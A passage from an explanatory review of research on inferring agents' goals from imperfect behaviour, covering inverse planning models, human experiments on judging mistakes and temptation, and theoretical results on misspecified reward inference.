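5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the observer copies the strong ones and drops weak ones. It then revises some of them, either by trying another goal or by replanning from about the point where the hypothesis and the agent diverged.

Suppose the observer has ten hypotheses in which the agent wants the red gem and ten in which it wants the yellow one. In three of the red hypotheses, the agent plans to go through the first door. In the other seven it plans to fetch more keys, and in all the yellow ones it plans to walk straight to the yellow gem. When the agent opens the door, those three hypotheses keep their weight and the other 17 lose most of theirs. The observer is now nearly sure that the agent wants the red gem, and it can also explain the failure, because the agent overlooked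 the second door in all three plans.

The method also saves computation. A standard Boltzmann observer has to compute the value of every situation for every goal before it starts, and even the gem maze has about 100,000 situations. With SIPS, the observer extends only the plans that have run out.

### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two Boltzmann observers on four tasks. One observer sampled situations at random to estimate their values, because most of the tasks had too many situations to cover. The other had an unfair advantage because it was given the test situations in advance and used only those. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first when the agent was three quarters of the way through its path, and the average computing time per step.

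| Task (number of goals) | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge | SIPS, seconds | Boltzmann, seconds | With advance knowledge, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and passenger (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.9 | 154 | 7.0 |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.2 | 64 | 2.1 |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 | 1,069 | 6.0 |

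The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing on the gems and the server attacks, mostly because it never finished estimating the values it needed. A Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge beat SIPS at this stage on all four tasks, but SIPS was sometimes quicker to find the goal. In the gem maze, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 44% for that Boltzmann observer.

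These tests provide little evidence about wasted keys, because an agent can't fail irreversibly in most of the tasks. They also favour SIPS in one respect, since the researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same agent model that SIPS assumes. In a fairer test, five people controlled the agent. SIPS ranked their goals first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks, but the paper gives no Boltzmann result for these paths.

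The methods differ most clearly when the agent fails to reach its goal. In one example, the agent spent its only key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem, and SIPS correctly settled on blue. The Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge had already favoured red and still did. Its probabilities then stopped changing because the agent could no longer reach any gem, so no action was better than another for any goal. Another method, which assumes that agents can always still reach their goals, returned to equal probabilities for all three gems. In a second failure, this method chose yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach.

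Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to judge ten paths through the maze, six of which included a failure or an obvious inefficiency. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge. On one path, when the agent turned back to collect a key it had walked past, people and SIPS switched to the blue gem as the likely goal. The Boltzmann observer still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because under its model the return could be a series of random steps. This was only a pilot study, with eight participants according to the paper and five according to its supplement.

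### What people infer from mistakes

Alanqary and colleagues followed up the pilot with larger experiments and a model that includes three kinds of mistake. An agent can plan badly because its search was too short, as in SIPS. It can also make a mistake when acting, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. The model represents this as a small chance of a random action at each step. Finally, an agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. For example, someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" might build "paer", then notice and fix it.

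In the gem experiment, the researchers recruited 20 people and analysed the answers of 18. In the block experiment, they recruited 32 and analysed the answers of 27. They designed 16 animations for each experiment. Some showed an agent that made no mistakes, and the rest were built around a particular kind of mistake. The animations paused several times for participants to pick the goal or goals that seemed most likely.

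The full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than any of the simpler models. In the "paer" animation, people became confident that the word was "pear" once all four letters were in the tower, despite the wrong order. The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to build from "paer".

The Boltzmann model's best β for the gems was 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. Each step carried a penalty of 1, so at this β a detour of two extra steps is 78% as likely as the direct route. The model could fit people's judgements of the failed plans only by assuming a barely purposeful agent, as in the table above. For the blocks, where the agent could undo its mistakes, the best β was 2.

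Simpler models did as well as the full model, or slightly better, on some mistakes. When the agent in the maze only took a few wrong steps, the Boltzmann model and a version without planning mistakes matched people slightly better than the full model. The Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes with the blocks, probably because the agent needed only one or two actions to recover, which looks much like random noise. Removing action mistakes from the full model made it the worst model on the blocks. So adding a short search to a model is useful, but the model still needs random slips.

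A later model, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), combines the two by limiting how much the agent can search at each step, then applying the softmax rule to the values the agent has found so far. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) keeps the ordinary softmax rule with an optimal planner instead of a limited search. The paper argues that this approach covers unsystematic mistakes, but acknowledges that it leaves out more structured ones.

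People didn't always need to identify a mistake to infer the goal. After each of the last two animations, the researchers asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake. Nobody reported one when there was none, and participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% with the blocks. But with the blocks, they correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. An observer may therefore discount a mistake without being able to say later what it was.

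### Temptation and false beliefs

The agent with the key could have avoided its mistake by planning further ahead. Other people know what they ought to do but repeatedly fail to do it. If a man smokes every day but wishes he could stop, an observer who treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that he wants to smoke. The observer will still predict his behaviour well, so accurate predictions won't reveal the error.

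*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models such cases with hyperbolic discounting, a standard account of temptation and procrastination. The agent divides the value of each outcome by 1 + k × delay, where k measures its impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are moved 30 days later, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, but when day 30 comes it will change its mind and take the $100.

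The same reversal can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to the agent and a doughnut shop 6. The shop is four steps away and the café is two steps beyond it. With k = 1 and the delay measured in steps, the café's discounted value at the start is 10/7, or 1.43, and the shop's is 6/5, or 1.2, so the agent sets off for the café. When the agent reaches the shop, the shop's value is 6 and the café's is only 10/3, or 3.3, so the agent goes into the shop.

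Evans and colleagues call this agent Naive, because it expects to go on ranking the options as it does now. A Sophisticated agent predicts the change and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. Both routes look wasteful to an observer who assumes ordinary efficiency. The model infers the agent's preferences, impatience, beliefs and noise together, so it can also explain the longer route by a false belief. For instance, the agent may have been heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed.

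The researchers tested these explanations on people in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 participants had already seen the agent choose the café twice. They then saw either the Naive or the Sophisticated route and rated several explanations. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for the Naive route, and avoiding temptation for the Sophisticated one.
- In the second, 71 participants saw one of the routes without any history and wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned a false belief or an ordinary preference than temptation. The model agreed with them on which three explanations were the most likely for each route.
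- In the third, 50 participants saw the agent end up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Even so, 54% judged that the agent preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The third result shows that many people don't assume an agent's most frequent choice is its favourite, but it doesn't establish what most people would conclude. An even split is within the paper's margin of error of 7 percentage points, and the usual calculation for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a wider margin of about 14.

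All three experiments used people's judgements as the standard, since the agents were drawings with no actual preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

### Inferring how much an agent thought

Both SIPS and the model of Alanqary and colleagues allow for short searches, but their main purpose is to infer the goal. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Jacob, Gupta and Andreas also try to measure how much computation the agent used.

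They give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In a maze where both are easy to find, it goes to the orange star. In a maze where the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not any longer, it goes to the blue one. The softmax rule depends only on the true value of each option, so it predicts the same choice in both mazes. The agent's limited search explains the difference, and a helper who understood this could offer a hint about the route instead of concluding that the agent preferred the blue star.

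The observer averages over the budgets the agent might have had:

P(action | goal) = Σ P(action | goal, budget) × P(budget)

This has the same form as the earlier average over planners, but here the planners differ only in how long they run. Calculating the sum takes little compute for any algorithm that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. A 20-step search produces the answer of every shorter search along the way, so the observer has to run it only once.

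Jacob and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In a maze with five exits, five simulated agents searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead. In a colour game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget there was the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examined. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

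| Task | What the observer predicts | Inferred budget | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The agent's next move | 44 | 20 |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | The colour the speaker meant | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colours, games grouped by difficulty | The colour the speaker meant | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | The player's next move | 44.17 | 43.77 |

The comparison model infers β for the mazes and colours. For chess, it infers how much players rely on their first impression of a move rather than on search.

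The large advantage is in the maze, where the researchers generated the agents' moves with their own model and then tried to recover its settings. With real people, the differences were tiny. In chess, the model made about 50 more correct predictions among 12,040 moves. The chess test also doesn't measure goal inference, since the model assumes everyone is trying to win.

The inferred budgets are more convincing. The model inferred more search for chess players who had higher ratings, faced stronger opponents or had more time per game. In the colour game, it inferred that the weakest players didn't reason about the listener, while stronger players sometimes did. It also inferred that speakers went beyond literal descriptions only in the hardest games.

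### Keeping the excuses in check

Each kind of mistake added to a model lets it explain more behaviour, including behaviour to which a simpler model would rightly assign a low probability. The planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is the extreme case, because it produces the agent's behaviour whatever goal it is given. An observer who allowed for enough kinds of mistake could attribute any goal to the agent and explain any conflicting behaviour as a mistake.

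Bayes' rule gives some protection, because an excuse that works only in special circumstances gets a low likelihood overall. In the walk to lunch, with the doughnut still worth 6, the café must be worth between 8.4 and 18 for the agent to set out for it and then give in. If the observer initially considered all values from 0 to 100 equally likely, fewer than 10% of those values would produce this walk. Evans and colleagues explain the results of their second experiment similarly, saying that temptation requires a narrow range of preferences, so an explanation that fits a wider range does better unless there is other evidence.

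This protection depends on the priors and the observer's settings, which the researchers choose. In the third experiment, for example, the model's 59% probability for the café rises if the observer assigns a lower prior probability to very noisy agents. So each model needs a further check.

The main limitation of SIPS is that it can only explain mistakes that come from a limited search guided by a particular guess about distance. It can explain why an agent spends its key on a door near the gem it wants, but not why it throws the key away in an empty corner. The researchers also varied the agent's search settings while keeping the observer's fixed. In the gem maze, SIPS ranked the right goal first between 53% and 77% of the time at the three-quarter point, compared with 73% when the settings matched. The examples of failed plans are less controlled, because the observer measured distance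 through the maze in one example and straight across the grid in the other.

Alanqary and colleagues used one set of parameters for all 16 animations in each experiment. In a shorter workshop version, also called *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, they fitted the parameters separately to each animation, reasoning that people adjust to each individual they watch. Separate fitting gave correlations of 0.88 and 0.89, only slightly higher than the 0.87 and 0.86 for shared parameters, which suggests that the model's success doesn't depend on adjusting the parameters for each animation. However, they fitted and scored the model on the same judgements, without the separate test scenes that Baker and colleagues used for the 2009 mazes.

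Jacob and colleagues have the best check, because chess ratings and time limits don't depend on their model. If the budget merely absorbed prediction errors, there would be no particular reason to expect it to rise with a player's rating.

Simulations can test whether an observer could infer an agent's limitation from its behaviour. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated agents that see an object, have to remember it while crossing a maze, and then turn towards the matching exit. An agent with a poor memory goes back to check, while one with no memory guesses without looking. The observer estimated the rate of forgetting almost exactly within 100 steps, but after fewer steps it couldn't distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 60%. It also started with a model of how these agents forget, and nobody has such a precise model of how a person forgets.

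More data may not help if a limitation rarely affects what the agent does. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook traffic cones, ice and parked cars. Their observer saw 125 drives by each driver and estimated the bias about cones more accurately than the bias about parked cars. The simulation penalizes hitting a parked car so heavily that even drivers who tend to overlook parked cars usually pay attention to them, which leaves the observer with little evidence of the bias.

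A model of mistakes can also predict people's actions better without much changing what it infers they want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. In their model, how far ahead a person plans can vary from moment to moment. It predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard model that assumes people plan over the whole future. A program that imitated people without inferring what they wanted did better than both models (68.9% and 79.4%).

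The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred with the two planning models correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from repeated runs of their own model correlated only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. So for these tasks, changing the assumed planner altered the inferred rewards little more than rerunning the same model did. But in the wasted key example, the two planning models lead to different inferred goals, and such cases are the best test of whether a more complicated model of mistakes is worth having.

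## Odd movements, erratic agents and the observer's own limits

People waste effort for reasons other than bad planning. Some bounce as they walk, and some weave about when in a good mood. An observer who treats every extra movement as noise, or as a clue to a goal, will misread them. Observers also have to judge which path would have been efficient, and they may not find the best one themselves.

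### Learning how someone moves

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, proposed that people compare an agent's movements with how that agent usually moves, rather than with the shortest possible path. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and subtracted them when interpreting what it was doing. In the second, people explained behaviour in their own words. How readily they attributed a superfluous movement to a goal depended on how efficient the agent was by its own standard, not on the path's objective efficiency, so the same detour could seem purposeful in one agent and meaningless in another.

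Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger published this work as a one-page abstract without sample sizes, statistics or a description of what people saw. Readers can tell the direction of both results but not the size of the effects.

A single β for everyone can't capture such habits. Suppose, for example, a woman crossing a yard hops on every third step, whatever is on the ground. The observer can't see the ground and thinks there is a 10% chance of a puddle at any given spot. A hop wastes 2 units of effort on dry ground and saves 2 if there is a puddle. The table gives the observer's confidence, after seeing one hop, that there is a puddle.

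| What the observer uses | Hop on a third step | Hop on any other step |
|---|---|---|
| The same β for everyone (1) | 45% | 45% |
| Her own β (0.35), based on how often she hops | 18% | 18% |
| Her habit | 10% | 91% |

An observer who knows that she hops on every third step, with or without a puddle, learns nothing from those hops. On other steps, this observer expects her to hop 1% of the time over dry ground and 88% of the time over a puddle. An observer who uses a shared β instead treats her habitual hops as stronger evidence of a puddle than they are, and the unusual hop as weaker evidence than it is. Learning her personal β reduces the first error but worsens the second, because β describes how much effort she wastes but not when.

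In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues built an observer that learns a separate β for each agent. They tested it on the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), a set of tasks based on experiments with infants. In one task, the observer watches an agent eight times, either going round a barrier or following the same curved path with no barrier in the way. The agent then takes an inefficient path, which should be more surprising if it was efficient before. The model judged this correctly in 96.6% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for the best of three neural networks. But a model can pass this test by tracking how much effort an agent wastes, without learning what kind of detour it tends to make.

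Infants may expect more efficiency from an inefficient agent than a low β implies. The benchmark's designers say that infants who see an agent move inefficiently from the start form no expectations about its later actions. But in Liu and Spelke's third experiment, infants who had watched pointless jumps still seemed to expect an efficient jump once there was a barrier to clear.

### Accidental, random or done for its own sake

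When a movement serves no obvious purpose, an observer can conclude that it was accidental, that it was random, or that the agent simply wanted to move that way. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, tested when adults draw these conclusions. Participants watched a cartoon character called Tim and answered the question "What was Tim's intention?" in their own words. The table shows how many said Tim simply wanted to make those movements, and how many gave an external goal, such as reaching or moving something.

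| What participants saw | Movement as the goal | External goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tim jumps and slides, sorting balls into boxes | 0 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| The same movements in an empty space | 50 of 102 | 33 of 102 |
| The same path, but a machine moves Tim as he sleeps | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Tim carries a star and jumps towards a box | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Tim jumps towards the box, then away again | 10 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

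People judged the movement accidental when they could see an outside cause. All 30 participants who saw the machine said that Tim did not intend to move that way, and 27 said that he intended to sleep. Similarly, the infants tested by Woo and colleagues inferred no goal when a hand dropped limply onto an object.

Hardly anyone concluded that the movement was random. In the empty space, only 2 of 102 participants said Tim had no intention. The question may have encouraged them to find one, but people don't always accept a question's premise. When Schachner and Carey asked another group what secret Tim was keeping, 42 of 60 said that he had none or that they didn't know.

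A bigger limitation is that Tim's movements formed a regular pattern, alternating between left and right. Schachner and Carey suggest that people may take a pattern as evidence of intention, but they did not test an irregular path for comparison, so their experiments don't show when people would decide that an agent was moving at random.

People treated movement as the goal only when it was intentional and no external goal explained it well. Whether they saw movement as the goal also affected what they expected next. In the empty-space condition, 36 of the 43 people who said that Tim simply wanted to make the movements expected the pattern to continue. Among those who gave only an external goal, 15 of 26 expected this, which is close to chance.

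Schachner and Carey explain the results with Bayes' rule. Any movement could be a goal in itself, so the prior for such goals has to be divided among a vast number of possibilities. Suppose an observer gives movement for its own sake a 10% prior, spread evenly over 1,000 patterns, so that each pattern gets 0.01%. When there are balls to sort, sorting them has a 5% prior and makes Tim's movements 50% likely, so it is far more probable than the goal of making exactly those movements. Without balls, the best alternative might be that Tim is looking for something out of sight. If this also has a 5% prior but makes his exact movements only 0.1% likely, it is half as probable as the goal of making those movements.

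In another experiment, Schachner and Carey made Tim jump back and forth up to five times in front of the box. The number of participants who named movement as the goal stayed between 10 and 13 out of 30, however many times he turned back. Others thought of more complicated explanations, some saying that he was teasing the box and others that he was hesitating over whether to put the star in it, like the agent in the 2009 mazes that could change its goal.

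If the movement itself is the goal, it is no longer inefficient. A dancer who spins across a room is taking the most direct way to perform that dance. An observer can therefore keep the principle of rationality by including the movement among the agent's possible goals.

### When the observer misses the best plan

*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) studies situations where, unlike in the examples so far, the observer can't easily see which path is shortest. In its opening example, a robot must collect three parts to build a key for either an orange or a green door. The robot takes a route that could lead to the orange key, but it could have built that key by a shorter route, using other parts. A full inverse planner therefore infers that the robot wants the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada argue that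 people often choose orange because they consider only a few plans that are easy to predict.

Suppose that the orange key has a 10-step plan and a 14-step plan, and the robot's first moves fit only the longer one. Under a softmax rule with β = 0.5, a robot that wants the orange key chooses the longer plan 12% of the time. The green key has two equally short plans, and the first moves fit one of them, so a robot that wants the green key makes those moves 50% of the time. With equal priors, an observer who considers all four plans gives orange a posterior of 19%. An observer who uses the same rule and the same β but misses the 10-step plan thinks that a robot wanting orange had no alternative, and gives orange 67%.

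In the experiment, 47 people watched an agent collect coloured shapes on a grid to build a product. The grid held several copies of each shape, so the agent could build the same product in many ways. In each of nine tasks, participants saw part of the agent's path, chose the most likely of four products and rated all four. Their average ratings correlated at 0.765 with a full inverse-planning model and at 0.916 with a model that favours plans an observer could easily predict from the path so far. A shorter remaining plan counts as more predictable.

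The full model matched people less well when the agent had more types of shape left to collect, and so more possible plans. Across the nine tasks, the correlation between the number of types left and the model's fit was −0.71, compared with 0.12 for the predictability model. Most people matched the predictability model better than the full model, but a few showed the reverse, so some observers may have worked through more of the alternatives.

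Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks so that the two models would favour different products. The tasks are therefore good for comparing the models but don't show how often people misjudge efficiency in everyday life.

Another possible explanation for the results is that participants noticed the shorter plan but assumed that the agent had missed it, like the agents with short searches in the previous section. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show participants the shorter plan and ask again. Participants should change their answers if they had overlooked the plan themselves, but not if they had expected the agent to overlook it.

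### Starting with a simple model

An observer with limited time could start with simple assumptions and reconsider them only when they fail. Pöppel and Kopp (2019) turned this idea into a computer model in *Satisficing Mentalizing*. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough, and "mentalizing" means inferring mental states.

The researchers recorded 687 paths that people took through six mazes. They asked each person to solve two mazes in each of three conditions. In the first, people could see the whole maze and their exit. In the second, they could see the maze but had to find out which of four exits was theirs. In the third, they could see their exit but only the nearest walls. The full model covers four possible goals, 24 possible beliefs about which exit is where, and two possibilities for what the agent knows about the walls. Each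 simpler model fixes some of these in advance.

The switching model starts with the simplest assumption, that the agent knows everything the observer knows. It adds up how surprising each move is. When the total passes a threshold, it tests each simple model on the path so far and uses the one that fits best. It then raises the threshold by half, so that it doesn't keep repeating the test. The table shows the average total surprise for each path, where lower is better.

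| Model | Maze and exit visible | Exit to be found | Only nearby walls visible | Average time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| Simplest | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 |

The switching model took less than a tenth of the full model's time and predicted people's moves at least as well. However, the full model should not have done so badly when people could see the whole maze and their exit, because it includes the simplest model's assumptions as one of its 48 combinations of beliefs. With exact Bayesian updating and equal priors, it could never score more than about 3.9 points (the natural logarithm of 48) worse than the simplest model, but the average gap was 15.3. This is probably because the full model updates its estimate of where the agent thinks the exits are using only what the agent can see, not which way the agent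 walks.

The switching model also seems to benefit from hindsight, because after a switch it receives the new model's score for the whole path. The comparison shows that simple models can save a lot of time, but it is weak evidence that considering more possibilities makes an observer less accurate.

### Do people take the same shortcuts?

In *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) showed 185 people four of these recorded paths and asked them at 22 points where the player wanted to go. The observers could always see what lay behind each exit, but in two of the recordings the player had to find out. Observers tended to choose the nearest exit. They also often assumed that players knew what was behind an exit, even after the players had turned away from two wrong ones.

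One group of observers answered only the question about the destination. Their answers correlated at 0.40 with a Bayesian model of a player who starts out not knowing which exit is which, and at 0.85 with one of a player who knows. The best unmodified model, which correlated at 0.94, makes a single guess, usually a nearby exit, and replaces it when the player's moves fit it badly.

The 0.40 figure probably exaggerates how far people were from ideal reasoning. The experimenters had told them that some players knew the exits, so an ideal observer would have allowed for both kinds of player. That model does not, and in two of the four recordings it gave all four exits the same probability throughout.

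A better sign of a shortcut is that an extra question changed people's answers. When a second group first had to say whether the player knew which exit was which, they answered "I do not know" to the destination question 14.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% in the other group. The extra question gave no information about the player, so it should not have affected an ideal observer.

The distance an agent has to travel also seems to affect whether observers project their own knowledge onto it. In *Less Egocentric Biases in Theory of Mind When Observing Agents* by Pöppel, Kopp and Marsella (2021), 242 people watched an agent look for a book on three bookshelves. After checking one shelf in vain, the agent could go to a nearer shelf or to the one that held the book. When the book's shelf was only slightly further away, observers who could see the book were more likely than others to predict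 that the agent would go straight there, even though its first stop suggested that it didn't know where the book was. When that shelf was much further away, seeing the book made no significant difference.

Observers may think harder about what an agent knows when a wrong turn would mean a long detour. But they may just find the nearer shelf a more obvious next stop when the other is far away, which would require no thought about the agent's beliefs.

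Reaching movements provide similar evidence. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of someone reaching for one of 18 objects on a table, and paused the videos at different points. Early in a reach, and when there was an obstacle, a model that simulates the least effortful way to move the body predicted people's guesses about the target slightly better than simpler rules did. As the hand got closer to the object, extending the path of the wrist predicted the guesses increasingly well. People may therefore simulate the body only when a simpler rule would fail, although the small differences make this hard to establish.

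### Efficiency as the observer judges it

These results suggest that people judge efficiency relative to a particular agent, which Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger's results support, and only as well as they can work it out, which Nakahashi and Yamada's support. They don't show that people stop expecting agents to be efficient. The preference for the nearest exit is harder to interpret, because an observer could choose it without thinking about effort.

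This version of the claim also helps explain why the standard model did so well in the 2009 mazes. The agents were unfamiliar dots without regular quirks, and there was usually a single wall, so people could easily see the alternatives. A model with one β and a perfect planner would therefore produce much the same judgements as an observer who learns habits and considers only a few plans.

However, the weaker claim is harder to test. If researchers can decide after seeing participants' answers how the agent usually moves and which plans the observer overlooked, they can make almost any judgement look like an expectation of efficiency. They would need to measure both separately, by showing participants the agent's usual movements beforehand and asking them to find the shortest route to each goal. If people who knew the agent's habits and had found the short routes still favoured a goal that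 the agent's path was a poor way to reach, that would be evidence against even the weaker claim.

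## When the assumed planner is wrong: how large the error is and whether it can be learned away

An observer that acts on its inferences needs them to match what the agent wants, whether or not human observers would agree. Most of the theory on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's whole reward function from its behaviour rather than picking one goal from a list.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which kinds of misspecification are harmless. It assumes an observer that knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and that finds a reward function that would produce exactly this behaviour under the assumed planner. Because the observer's data is already complete, any serious error must come from its assumptions, and more data wouldn't help.

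Inferred rewards can meet a weaker or a stronger standard. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies as the true rewards, so a helper who followed them perfectly would do what is best for the agent. The stronger standard also requires them to rank all the imperfect policies correctly.

### What a Boltzmann observer can get wrong

Suppose the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with some positive β. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred rewards are guaranteed to have the right optimal policies if and only if the agent's real planner does two things, whatever the agent's rewards are:

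- It gives every action some probability in every situation.
- In every situation, its most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones.

The theorem covers problems with a finite number of situations and actions, and it assumes the observer is right about what each action leads to and how much the agent discounts the future.

A commuter might value the train 1 unit more than the bus and pick the better option 80% of the time, however much better it is. Her behavior meets both conditions, though it doesn't follow the softmax rule. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 1 infers that she values the train ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, units more than the bus, which gets her preference right but overstates its size. If she instead takes the bus 60% of the time out of habit, the observer wrongly infers that she prefers the bus by 0.41 units, and becomes more confident of this the longer they watch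 her.

To meet the stronger standard, the observer can be wrong only about β. Suppose the commuter can also walk, and values the train at 3, the bus at 2 and walking at 0. She takes the train 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The observer correctly infers that she likes the train best, but wrongly concludes that she likes the bus and walking equally. On a day without trains, it would have no reason to suggest the bus over walking.

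The stronger guarantee also doesn't cover an agent whose β varies between situations, though the observer still gets the optimal policies right. If the observer assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly, no misspecification is harmless. Allowing for noise therefore makes the observer more robust, even if the noise has the wrong form.

A wrong β is harmless here because the observer in the theorem sees everything and can rescale the rewards. The error changes the size of the rewards but not their order. A wrong β made the observer at the fork badly overconfident because that observer saw only a few turns and had to choose between goals whose rewards it could not rescale.

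### Small errors about time and chance

The observer also needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes later. Researchers' estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far off the inferred rewards can be on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies correctly, to 1, where the rewards rank them in exactly the opposite order. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred rewards at about 0.5 on this scale.

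The problem comes from rewards that cancel out. Suppose an evening out gives 950 units of pleasure and a headache the next day takes away 1,000. If the agent values tomorrow at 95% of today, the two add up to zero and have no effect on its choices. An observer who assumes this rate can't tell whether these rewards belong in the reward function. But if the agent really values tomorrow at 96%, the evening is worth −10 overall. If both rewards are multiplied by 1,000, they still cancel out at the rate the observer assumes, but the evening is worth −10,000 to the agent, which could outweigh everything else it wants.

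Errors about probabilities have the same effect. If an action has two equally likely results, adding 1,000 to the reward for the first and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the action's average value unchanged. If the first result actually has a probability of 51%, the same change raises the average by 20.

These are worst cases that depend on large rewards almost cancelling, so an observer who can rule out such rewards may be safe. If the agent cares about only one event, such as arriving at a particular place, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This makes inferring a single destination much safer than inferring everything a person values. But Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards helps only if the agent's true rewards are still among them.

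### Mistakes that reveal preferences

The theorems show what can go wrong, but not how large the error usually is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured this in *Human irrationality* with simulated agents, because researchers can't choose a real person's biases and don't know the person's true rewards. They changed one part of an ideal planner at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality.

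| Bias | How the agent departs from ideal planning |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of its actions are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad results |
| Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to differences between large rewards, and can weigh losses more than gains |
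| Extremal | Cares about the best moment rather than the total |
| Myopic discounting | Discounts the future too steeply |
| Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Is especially impatient about the near future |

In the main test, the observer watched agents in 20 small random environments and inferred which of 64 possible reward functions each agent had. It knew each agent's bias and used exact Bayesian inference. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer inferred rewards better than from a perfectly rational agent. Strong optimism improved inference most, followed by the illusion of control at a setting where agents underestimated their control.

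Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse. So the experiment shows that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour, but not that it usually is.

The proof uses a choice between two options. Suppose the commuter prefers the train to the bus by 1, 2 or 3 units. If she is perfectly rational, she always takes the train, so the observer learns nothing about how much she prefers it. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes the train 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so the observer can infer how much she prefers it from how often she takes it. The size of the preference matters if, for example, a helper has to decide whether the train is worth a higher fare.

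This works only if the observer knows β. A wrong β is harmless for choosing between the train and the bus, but not for deciding about the fare.

Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into a lane between two slower cars. The drivers gave one of four weights to keeping up their speed, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. One method estimated the probability of each weight. Another estimated all of a driver's weights together, and the table shows how similar its estimates were to the true weights (1 is a perfect match). The last column gives the score of a car that acted on these estimates, where 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is driving straight on at a constant speed.

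| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true speed weight | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Score when acting on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, 25% means the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, whatever their weight on speed. With a shorter horizon, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their weight. The last column shows that poor inference harmed the driving less than the similarity scores might suggest. The researchers started the second method's search at the true weights, which made them easier to find.

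### The cost of treating a bias as noise

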